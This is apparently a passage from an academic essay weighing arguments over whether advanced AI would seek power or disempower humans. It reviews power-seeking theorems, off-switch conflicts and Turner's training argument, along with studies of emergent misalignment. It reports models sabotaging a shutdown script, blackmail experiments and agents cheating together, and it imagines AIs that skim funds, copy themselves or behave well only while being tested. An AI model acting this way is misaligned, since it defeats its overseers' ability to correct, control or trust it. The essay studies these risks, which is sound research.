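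The remaining objection is called "the motivational inertness of involution". An involution here is a rearrangement of an agent's values made by swapping them in pairs. Suppose an agent values being off at 3, each place in one room at 2, and each place in a second room at 1. It will switch itself off. If we swap the 3 with one of the 1s, it will head for the second room. But the agent acts on the values it has, so we learn little from the swap about what it will do.

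The swaps would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with the other values, but Thorstad doubts that we can infer this from the count. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we swap the numbers, he becomes a robber, so half of the arrangements favour robbery. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, three-quarters of the arrangements put a crime at the top. But adding crimes to the list does not change how likely Thorstad was to grow up to be a criminal.

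He is right that the number of arrangements isn't the number of ways an agent could easily have turned out. But his comparison is too favorable to machines, because we have experience of many people who don't rob old ladies and none of superintelligences. Krakovna and Kramar partly answered him by counting only the goals that fit an agent's training record, but they also had to assume that training selects among those goals at random.

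In an earlier version of the paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) raised more objections. He complained that the theorems treat agents as wise enough to overthrow humanity but foolish enough for simple models of reinforcement learning to describe. He also said that the theorems assume almost nothing about the designers. They could therefore show what might happen if nobody used any judgement in building a machine, but we want to know what happens if somebody does.

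### Would getting rid of people keep options open?

Gallow objects to a different step in the argument. He agrees that an agent with randomly chosen desires is biased towards choices that leave it more choices later. But he doesn't think it follows that such an agent would want people out of the way, even though they might interfere with it.

One reason is that other people force decisions on us. Anyone with neighbours has to decide whether to answer their letters, trade with them or move away. A machine alone in the universe might face relatively few choices.

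He also points out that a choice can allow for more choices later without making them likely. Suppose his imaginary superintelligence, Sia, can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of dying. If she survives, she gets the same choice again, for up to ten rounds. She can stop before any of the ten rounds or play them all, which gives her eleven plans. Ten of them begin with pulling the trigger, so if she is equally likely to adopt any plan, she will probably pull it. She would then favor having more choices ahead of her without being careful about her own survival.

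Gallow also finds a bias towards plans that leave less to chance. A plan to get rid of people could depend heavily on how they fight back, and so leave a great deal to chance, though a world without them might be more predictable. And even if such a plan were somewhat more likely than others, it could still be very unlikely. People who pick a number between one and a billion, he says, are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to pick either.

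This part of Gallow's argument is mainly about extinction and is less persuasive about domination. A machine that ruled people could still bargain with them and give them orders, and they could no longer overrule it. If people are a source of choices, ruling them might give the machine more choices than living with them as equals or living without them.

### Robust plans and control of resources

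Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, think that the usual argument for AI risk runs together three kinds of power:

- Resource control power is the ability to allocate or withhold things that matter to humanity, such as money, oxygen or iron, and to direct what people do. The president of the United States has a great deal of it. A machine that controlled one of Jupiter's moons wouldn't have much, however useful it found the moon.
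- Goal robust power is being well placed to achieve a particular goal whatever happens. If two people are taking the bus to the airport and only one has money for a taxi, that person has more of it.
- Goal agnostic power is being well placed to achieve many different goals, in the eyes of an observer who doesn't know which one the agent has.

Turner and colleagues' definition of power is goal-agnostic. It is useful for forecasting, but an agent that knows what it wants has no reason to care what would help with other goals. Levinstein and Rushing expect capable agents with distant goals to seek goal-robust power, and they think the danger to humanity comes mainly from resource control.

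Whether an agent that wants robust plans will try to control resources depends on its goal and its abilities. Most people would take an easy $10 million, but many would go out of their way to avoid becoming president, because the job makes it hard to play professional baseball or avoid reporters. A machine whose goal is to calculate pi might seize the world's chip factories, or it might decide that its supply of chips is safest if a healthy economy keeps making and improving them. Levinstein and Rushing also imagine it seeding the galaxy with hardy microbes engineered to do the calculation.

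They can also imagine cases where taking over would be among the best plans. People might threaten the machine's survival, perhaps by building a rival to it, or it might need huge quantities of a raw material that people also need. The machine might also kill people as a side effect of something else, as people kill animals when they clear land.

They conclude that no one should be very confident either way, and their personal estimate is a 25 percent chance that an advanced system will pursue power in a way that threatens humanity's existence. Thorstad finds much the same gap in the argument, but he wants a stronger argument to match the attention that governments now give the subject. The 25 percent figure is a guess, but Thorstad doesn't offer a lower one, and his objections to the arguments for the disempowerment claim don't show that the claim is false.

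### When people need the same resources

People most often connect "power to" with "power over" by arguing that resources are limited, so a machine that gets more of them leaves less for everyone else. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, the threat comes from indifference, not malice.

Thorstad's earlier paper describes a formal model from 2015 in which Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares divide the universe into regions. An agent adds up how much it values the state of each region, and can move resources between them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares find that the agent won't mind draining a region it doesn't care about, and will prefer to drain a region if it can gain more by using the resources elsewhere.

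Suppose an agent runs a computing centre above a valley and can divert the valley's hundred units of water. The first unit is worth 1 to its goal, the second 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on. If the agent doesn't care about the valley at all, it takes all hundred, because even the last is worth 0.01. If it subtracts 0.15 for each unit the valley loses, it stops after six, since the seventh is worth only about 0.143. But if it subtracts only 0.005 per unit, it takes everything, although it cares about the valley a little.

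Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that AI systems might want some power but not enough to seek human extinction. They compare such systems to countries, which compete for power but don't usually obliterate all their rivals, perhaps because they care at least modestly about foreigners. In the valley, a modest penalty of 0.15 works, but 0.005 is too small, which is a small-scale example of Thorstad's catastrophic underweighting.

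The agent's opportunities matter as well. If it could get as much seawater as it liked for 0.002 a unit, even the agent that hardly cares about the valley would leave the river alone. The agent that doesn't care at all would still drain the river first, because it loses nothing by doing so. Gallow makes the fair general point that without knowing an agent's goals, we have no reason to think that its power and humanity's are zero-sum, meaning that one side can gain only what the other loses. But when both sides need the same river, the conflict over it is close to zero-sum.

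So this reply holds only if the agent wants a lot of something that people also need, cares little about their losing it, and has no easier way to get it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects to another assumption, that an intelligent agent has one overriding goal that determines everything else it pursues. Humans don't have such a goal, and the paper predicts that AI with values learned from human writing won't either. But an agent with many goals will still drain the valley if none of them concerns the people who live there.

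### Who controls the off switch

A conflict over shutdown doesn't depend on scarce resources. If people can switch a machine off whenever they like, the machine can't also control whether it keeps running, so it seems that one side can gain control only if the other loses it.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) replies to Gallow, who found no general bias towards survival among agents with random desires. The paper accepts his result and argues instead from what a goal requires. A machine will do worse at any goal that takes a week of continuous work if somebody shuts it down on Wednesday. The paper infers that people are a liability to the machine, even if it is not hostile to them.

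The point about Wednesday is true almost by definition, but it applies only if the goal takes a week of running and the machine counts an early stop as a loss. A machine built to put its owner's instructions above the task wouldn't count it as a loss. People can also be useful to a machine because they supply its electricity and repair its hardware, and as Levinstein and Rushing note, a machine without a body might want them around to trade with.

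Even a machine that does disable its off switch has only ended other people's power over it. Similarly, a teenager who puts a lock on her bedroom door gains no power over her family, though she would have some if she were also the only one who could turn on the heating. If the machine already runs something people depend on, such as the pumps for the valley's water, they have to put up with whatever it does with the pumps. So the step from escaping control to having control needs a further premise about what people had already handed over to the machine.

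### When taking over is easy

Some of these considerations would matter less to an extremely powerful agent. It wouldn't fear retaliation, and it could replace the people who repair its hardware. The case for expecting trouble is strongest when the agent could get nearly everything at little risk, as in Carlsmith's and Tarsney's discussions of overwhelming power.

If an agent is certain to succeed at taking over, the condition from the last section reduces to V − i > S, where V is now the value to the agent of near-absolute power, S is the value of carrying on as it is, and i is its objection to taking over. Suppose V is 0.99. If the agent is already doing well, with S at 0.9, an objection of 0.1 is enough to stop it. If S is 0.3, the objection would have to be about 0.7.

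This reply therefore depends on an opportunity that no present system has. It also depends on premises about the agent's values, namely that it wants much more than it already has and doesn't object too strongly to getting it. Tarsney doesn't claim to have established all of this. For most of his definitions of power, he doesn't estimate how much more likely an agent is to choose more power than less, and he doesn't defend the view that AI will be hard to align. He says only that there is "a non-trivial grain of truth" in the idea that power is a convergent goal.

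Thorstad wouldn't rob the bank even if he were sure to get away with it, so an easy opportunity isn't enough to make someone take it. But if an agent can avoid the routes to power it objects to, as Carlsmith expects a very powerful agent could, its exact objections matter. An agent that objects only to lying and violence can look for a route that involves neither, such as making itself so useful that people hand over one decision after another. An objection to people losing control would rule out every route, because people would lose control on all of them.

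## Whether training could make an AI want power

If an AI objects to people losing control, that objection must have a source, which for most present systems is training. A desire for power would need a source too. Pinker, LeCun and Zador assume that machines lack this desire because they never evolved. Their conclusion about how machines will behave doesn't follow from this premise, but the premise could still be true, and whether it is matters to a company about to give an agent its passwords.

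### Dogs and wolves

*The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, makes the best case for the premise. It responds to Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who argues that AI systems do evolve. On a standard definition, natural selection happens whenever individuals vary, some variants multiply more than others, and offspring resemble their parents. AI models differ from one another, companies keep some and drop others, and new models inherit much from old ones. Natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures, so Hendrycks expects it to produce selfish and dominant AI.

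Boudry and Friederich accept that AI may meet the standard definition of natural selection, but they object that Hendrycks shifts between two senses of the term. The standard definition also covers dog breeding, while the evidence that selection produces selfishness comes from blind selection in the wild. Many dog breeds are meek because people killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding.

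An animal is usually considered domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that standard, AI is thoroughly domesticated. GPT-5 exists because people decided to build and release it, not because GPT-4 outcompeted other models in the wild. People also have every reason to weed out a model that looks deceitful or eager to dominate.

Hendrycks expects commercial competition to override this sort of care. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power became safer under competition because passengers and regulators demanded safety. They admit that AI has a much wider range of uses than a reactor and that its makers understand it less well.

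Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe", since an army could breed AI systems for killing, just as some people breed vicious dogs. If AI systems began copying themselves without supervision, they could "go feral", and Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this would be gravely dangerous. They set aside instrumental convergence as outside the scope of their paper. Their argument therefore removes one reason to expect machines that want power, but leaves open whether there are others.

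### What a breeder can't see

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think the comparison with livestock is too comforting. According to a summary by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they object that farmers have bred animals for traits that don't affect people's ability to control them, whereas developers will probably select AI for cognitive capacity, which may make it harder to control.

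In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answers that people have selected chess computers for cognitive capacity for decades without making them harder to control. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks intelligence brings a wish to escape, but a weaker one to Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who also worry about ability. A chess program can only play chess, however well it plays, while an agent with a company's passwords can do more damage as it gets cleverer, even if its motives stay the same.

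Boudry also considers their point that many people can now copy and modify AI models. He compares these people to the thousands of medieval farmers who bred crops according to different preferences. Some people will select for bad traits in AI models, but they will still be selecting deliberately.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that developers judge complex systems by their outward behaviour, and that such tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, grants this but says dog breeders also worked for millennia without knowing genetics. But breeding sometimes went wrong. Boudry and Friederich themselves mention potato varieties that turned poisonous.

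An AI that understood how people were selecting it could hide any selfishness it already had, whereas a potato can't work out which traits the farmer is looking for. Boudry and Friederich reply that this objection presupposes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. That is a fair defence against Hendrycks, but the selfishness could come from a source other than evolution, and people would then be selecting among systems that had a reason to look tame.

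### HAL and the chess program

Boudry (2026), in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*, extends the argument to self-preservation. Evolved animals carry lasting goals from one situation to the next, and survival serves nearly all of those goals. A chess program has a goal only in a loose sense, and it doesn't resist being unplugged one move before checkmate. Boudry thinks designers should give every AI goals that apply only while the system is running and always give way to new instructions.

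That is advice to designers, like LeCun's assurance that people will build AI to resemble an unambitious employee. The essay goes too far when it describes present systems. In the version on Human Progress, Boudry writes that today's language models are completely indifferent to interruption, but some of the models in Palisade's experiments sabotaged a shutdown script so that they could finish their maths problems. A model could do this without fearing death, but not if it were completely indifferent to interruption.

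In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that a model can't deceive anyone out of self-interest. A moth whose wings mimic something else doesn't know it is deceiving a bird, but the deception still serves an interest, because the moth's genes spread if it works. The future of a language model in use doesn't depend on whether it fools anybody, so he thinks it only appears to deceive. He also describes programmed goals as short-sighted and narrow. A commenter replied that agents already pursue goals for an hour or so, and that this period is growing quickly.

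Boudry seems right about a model that no longer learns from what it does. During training, however, a model is in roughly the kind of feedback loop he describes. The model acts, developers score the result, and an algorithm strengthens whatever in the network led to high scores. Patterns of behaviour survive and spread through the network this way, and gaining power could be one of them.

### Turner's argument from training

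Turner had given up on his early theorems as a guide to real systems. In 2024 he published a different argument on his website, TurnTrout. It doesn't count possible goals. It asks what training would strengthen, and has six premises:

1. People will set up AI systems to complete tasks reliably and on their own.
2. This process will reinforce, and generalise, behaviour that completes tasks reliably.
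3. Many tasks involve seeking power.
4. The AI will complete these tasks by seeking power.
5. Training will therefore repeatedly reinforce the AI for having sought power.
6. The parts of the network that training reinforces will probably give priority to gaining power for the AI's own sake, and not just for the user's benefit.

He concludes that the AI will probably seek power for itself when it can.

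The first two premises describe what companies are trying to do when they train agents. The third is plausible if "power" means ability. Translating a contract takes very little power, but running a project for a week can require getting login details, processors and a budget. The fourth is false when the user supplies everything the agent needs in advance, which is one reason to supply it that way. If the first four are true, the fifth more or less follows.

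The remaining premise, the sixth, is that an instrumental desire for power will probably become an intrinsic one. Turner points out that an AI that wants power temporarily, to do its job, and an AI that wants power for its own sake will both take power-seeking actions. When developers reward those actions, they could be strengthening either motive. This shows only that an intrinsic desire for power is possible, but the premise requires it to be probable.

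Whether training is likely to make an AI want power seems to depend on how often power is useless in training. Suppose the forecasting agent trains on 100 jobs, and reserving spare processors raises its score by 1 point on 95 of them and lowers it by 1 point on the other five. An agent that always reserves them gains 95 − 5, or 90 points. An agent that first checks whether they will help gains 95 points, but if it loses 0.1 points per job by checking, it ends up with 85, so training favours the agent that always reserves them. If the processors help on only 70 jobs, always reserving them gains 70 − 30, or 40 points, and checking first gains 70 − 10, or 60, so training favours the agent that checks.

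Developers could therefore make the sixth premise less likely to be true by including many jobs in training where extra power is a waste. Even an agent that always reserves processors might have learned only a habit about processors. It would have an intrinsic desire for power only if the disposition carried over to money, permissions and copies of the agent.

Turner describes a mild case and a severe one. In the mild case, the AI buys slightly more computing power than it needs "just in case", negotiates too aggressively, and skims a little of what it earns for its user into its own Bitcoin wallet. Apart from the skimming, each decision looks like an innocent mistake at worst. In the severe case, the AI copies itself to other machines and says that a backup will help it serve the user, which it might believe. Neither AI needs a long-term plan, and Turner thinks both could care about people.

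He compares this with sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell people what they want to hear. He hypothesises that people rewarded answers they liked, that flattery won approval on many different tasks, and that training therefore strengthened flattery in general. If he is right about sycophancy, a behaviour rewarded across many tasks can persist where it is no longer useful, though a chatbot could probably learn to flatter by accident much more easily than it could learn to acquire a server.

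A critic could say that an agent that keeps spare capacity is just being prudent, like a person who buys insurance, and in many cases that may be true.

### How his predictions stand

Turner made two predictions, which he called imprecise. He predicted that agents would be easier to steer towards seeking power than towards other goals, and that in situations unlike their training, they would seek power in ways that didn't seem to be part of any larger power-seeking plan. He thought both should apply to systems built within three years, that is, by 2027.

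The experiments already described provide little evidence about the first prediction. In *SysAdmin*, Gemini 2.5 Pro sought power when researchers told it to, but models follow many other instructions too. A proper test would give the same model equal amounts of training towards power and towards another goal of similar difficulty, then compare how strongly it adopted each.

The evidence on the second is better, and it mostly goes against Turner. Models in Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' tests rarely took a shortcut that didn't help with the task, and the agent that coordinated much of the cheating at Hugging Face apparently stopped trying once access looked useless. The agents there that shared tools they had no use for themselves fit Turner's prediction better, though they did so to help others.

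As of October 2026, neither prediction has clearly come true. Turner said that their failure would be some evidence against his view but would not refute it. The tests also covered only short tasks in a few settings, and developers' attempts to train power-seeking out of their models may be hiding the effect he expected.

### Motives learned from human writing

A model might also come to want power without being rewarded for seeking it. Language models first learn by predicting text, and people who want power wrote much of that text or appear in it.

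Francis Heylighen makes half of this argument in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. He thinks language models have no inner motive to survive or dominate, because they have no living body to maintain and their goals come from users. But he also thinks they absorb human values from text, which he welcomes because it means they learn ethics as well as grammar.

The two claims are hard to reconcile. If a model can learn from novels that one shouldn't betray a friend, it can also learn from them that one should get the better of a rival. Heylighen defines values as systematic preferences, so a model that consistently preferred options with more power would count as valuing power, whether or not it had a body. Boudry concedes something similar in his essay on HAL. He reads the blackmail experiments as role-play, but says nobody should give today's agents unrestricted access to their email and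 bank accounts, because models learn from people who lie and manipulate.

The best-known evidence comes from work on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code. In conversations unrelated to code, the models' output then included wishes to dominate people.

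In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 trivia questions with wrong answers or 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. They used Betley's coding data and some of their own. They then tried to reverse the harmful effects by training the same models on correct answers or secure code.

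At each stage they tested the model in three ways. They gave it 320 prompts designed to provoke abuse or dangerous advice, and had another copy of GPT-4.1 judge the worst of ten answers to each. They asked it to choose between harmless and harmful options in imaginary situations. They also asked it to rate itself, for instance as trusted or feared. In one indirect version, the prompt linked each of two languages to a trait, and the model rated itself by answering an unrelated question in one of them.

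Averaged over the three sizes, the scores were as follows, where 0 is harmless and 1 is as harmful as the scale allows.

| Training | Harmful answers | Harmful options chosen | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Wrong trivia, then correct trivia | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Insecure code, then secure code | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

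Before this training, the models' answers scored 0.07 for harm, and they never chose the harmful options. When the researchers asked the misaligned models to reflect freely on their goals, some responses showed deception, hostility to humans or signs of power-seeking. Training on wrong answers about trivia, which have nothing to do with power, had changed the models' stated goals.

One explanation is that a model learns to play many characters from its training text, and that training it on wrong answers makes it more likely to play a villain. If so, the model had already learned the villain character before the narrow training began. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026) found some support for this. The resulting misalignment was broad but uneven, and they could use the model's internal activity from before the narrow training to predict how well it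 would score on particular questions.

The villain a model learns from could also be human. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) examines whether what people write about AI makes models misbehave. The researchers built four models on different selections of text, one filtered and another with extra material about aligned AI. These two models started with the lowest rates of misalignment, but all four became misaligned after narrow training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports. Removing frightening stories about AI may therefore improve a model's ordinary behaviour, but the model could still learn from the many human villains in the remaining text.

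None of these results shows that an agent acquired a lasting desire for power. The scores mostly measured offensive answers and multiple-choice preferences, and a model that gives tyrannical answers may still be bad at taking control of a network. But the results make it hard to argue that a machine must lack human-like motives because it has no evolutionary history.

### Emotion concepts inside Claude

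A model's statements are indirect evidence of what is happening inside it. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate", they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that emotion. They averaged the model's internal activity over those stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions, which gave them a direction in that activity corresponding to the emotion.

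They then asked whether these directions affected what the model preferred. They had the model choose between every pair of 64 activities, showing each pair in both orders, and turned its choices into ratings like those of chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" direction tended to have higher ratings (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to have lower ones (−0.74).

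A correlation could arise even if the direction had no effect on the ratings, so Sofroniew and colleagues artificially strengthened a direction while the model read half of the activities. Strengthening "blissful" raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual chess scale, a gain of 212 points means that the model would choose an activity about 77 percent of the time over one that had been its equal. Sofroniew and colleagues also report that emotion directions influence how often the model resorts to blackmail.

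These are inner states, learned largely from human writing, that steer a model's choices, so they partly meet the definition of an unfelt desire. But they are concepts of emotions, not a desire for power, and most of them switch on and off depending on the text. Sofroniew and colleagues didn't find a persistent pattern of activity that tracked the assistant's own emotional state, though they say the model could track it in other ways.

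*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that an emotion reorganises an animal's attention, the speed of its decisions and what it is motivated to do. A frightened deer, for example, stops grazing and looks for cover. According to the paper, Claude's representations of emotion change its output without doing all of this. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) adds that a model can represent fear as belonging to a user or a character in a story. Better evidence that a model has its own emotion would be an internal structure that follows the model's history and circumstances and that human writing about emotions can't fully explain.

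We can apply the same test to power. Suppose we found a state in the forecasting agent that rose when the agent itself lost access to processors, and that led it to look for more. That would be stronger evidence that it wanted power than finding that it had learned the concept of ambition, since any model that can summarise *Macbeth* has learned that concept.

### When a model says that it wants power

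Suppose someone asks the forecasting agent what it wants, and it replies that it wants control over the whole company. That reply is weak evidence that it feels a desire for power, because a model trained on human writing could produce it whether or not it felt anything. The model first learned to predict human writing, which includes many similar sentences by people who did feel ambition.

It would also be strange, though not impossible, if 800 wrong answers about trivia gave GPT-4.1 an experience of malice and 800 correct ones took most of it away. A change in which character the model plays would explain the same results without any feeling. A model's denial that it wants anything is no better as evidence, because developers train models in how to talk about themselves and may have rewarded that answer.

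Human self-reports have their own problems, as the meta-analysis of power motives showed. But someone whose friend admits to ambition knows from her own experience that humans can have such feelings. She can't infer the same about a language model.

The statements may still be useful evidence of what a model will do. Across 15 versions of GPT-4.1, Vaugrante and colleagues found a correlation of 0.79 between how harmful a model's answers were and how harmful it rated itself, and of 0.90 between its answers and the options it chose. But a report can be informative in this way without any feeling behind it, as a fuel gauge's reading is.

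A model's statements about what it wants can be wrong even as a gauge of its behavior. After training on correct trivia, the models hardly ever chose harmful options, but their answers still scored 0.43 for harm. The researchers scored only the worst of ten answers, which exaggerates the gap somewhat. But the untrained models scored 0.07 under the same rule, so a good deal of the harm remained even when the models rarely stated a wish to cause it.

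### Why the motive still matters

The pursuit claim applies whether an agent wants power for its own sake or as a means to something else. Anyone responsible for a particular agent should still care which motive it has, because the two lead to different behaviour once circumstances change.

The forecasting agent with no objection to using another team's account takes the extra processors if its chance of success is above about 83 percent. A second agent could have the same values (0.98 for having the processors, 0.90 for doing without them and 0.50 for getting caught) plus an intrinsic desire for control, which adds 0.05 to the value of having the processors. It would take them if its chance of success were above about 75 percent. If the actual chance is 95 percent, both agents take the processors and the logs look the same.

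Then the company installs better software, which makes the extra processors useless for forecasting. Doing without them is now also worth 0.98, so the first agent has nothing to gain by taking them and leaves them alone whatever its chance of success. The second still takes them if its chance is above about 91 percent, so at 95 percent its behavior doesn't change. This remedy stops only the first agent, and the company could not have told from the earlier logs which agent it had.

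If an agent's desire for power is instrumental, removing the advantage of having power can be enough. The company can supply what the task needs or make clear that the task matters less than the rules. It has to do this again for each new task, since a different goal may give the agent a reason to want something else. If the desire is intrinsic, the company needs to change the agent itself or keep it away from things it could take. If the agent is only playing a role, the company may just need to describe the job differently.

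Turner worries that ordinary training can't make the change, because rewarding good results, or actions that look good, rewards both motives. He suggests looking for feedback that differs between the two, especially rewards based on the network's internal activity. The work on emotion concepts makes it more plausible that researchers could find useful information in that activity. Relying on such rewards would be risky, because a network rewarded for showing no internal sign of the unwanted motive might learn to hide the signs while keeping the motive.

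Testing an agent by making the extra power useless, as the new software did, does not require looking inside the network, but an agent that recognises it is being tested can leave the processors alone until the test ends. Turner adds that asking another AI to check the records may not help if training has given that AI the same desire for power, since it might accept "just in case" as a reasonable excuse.
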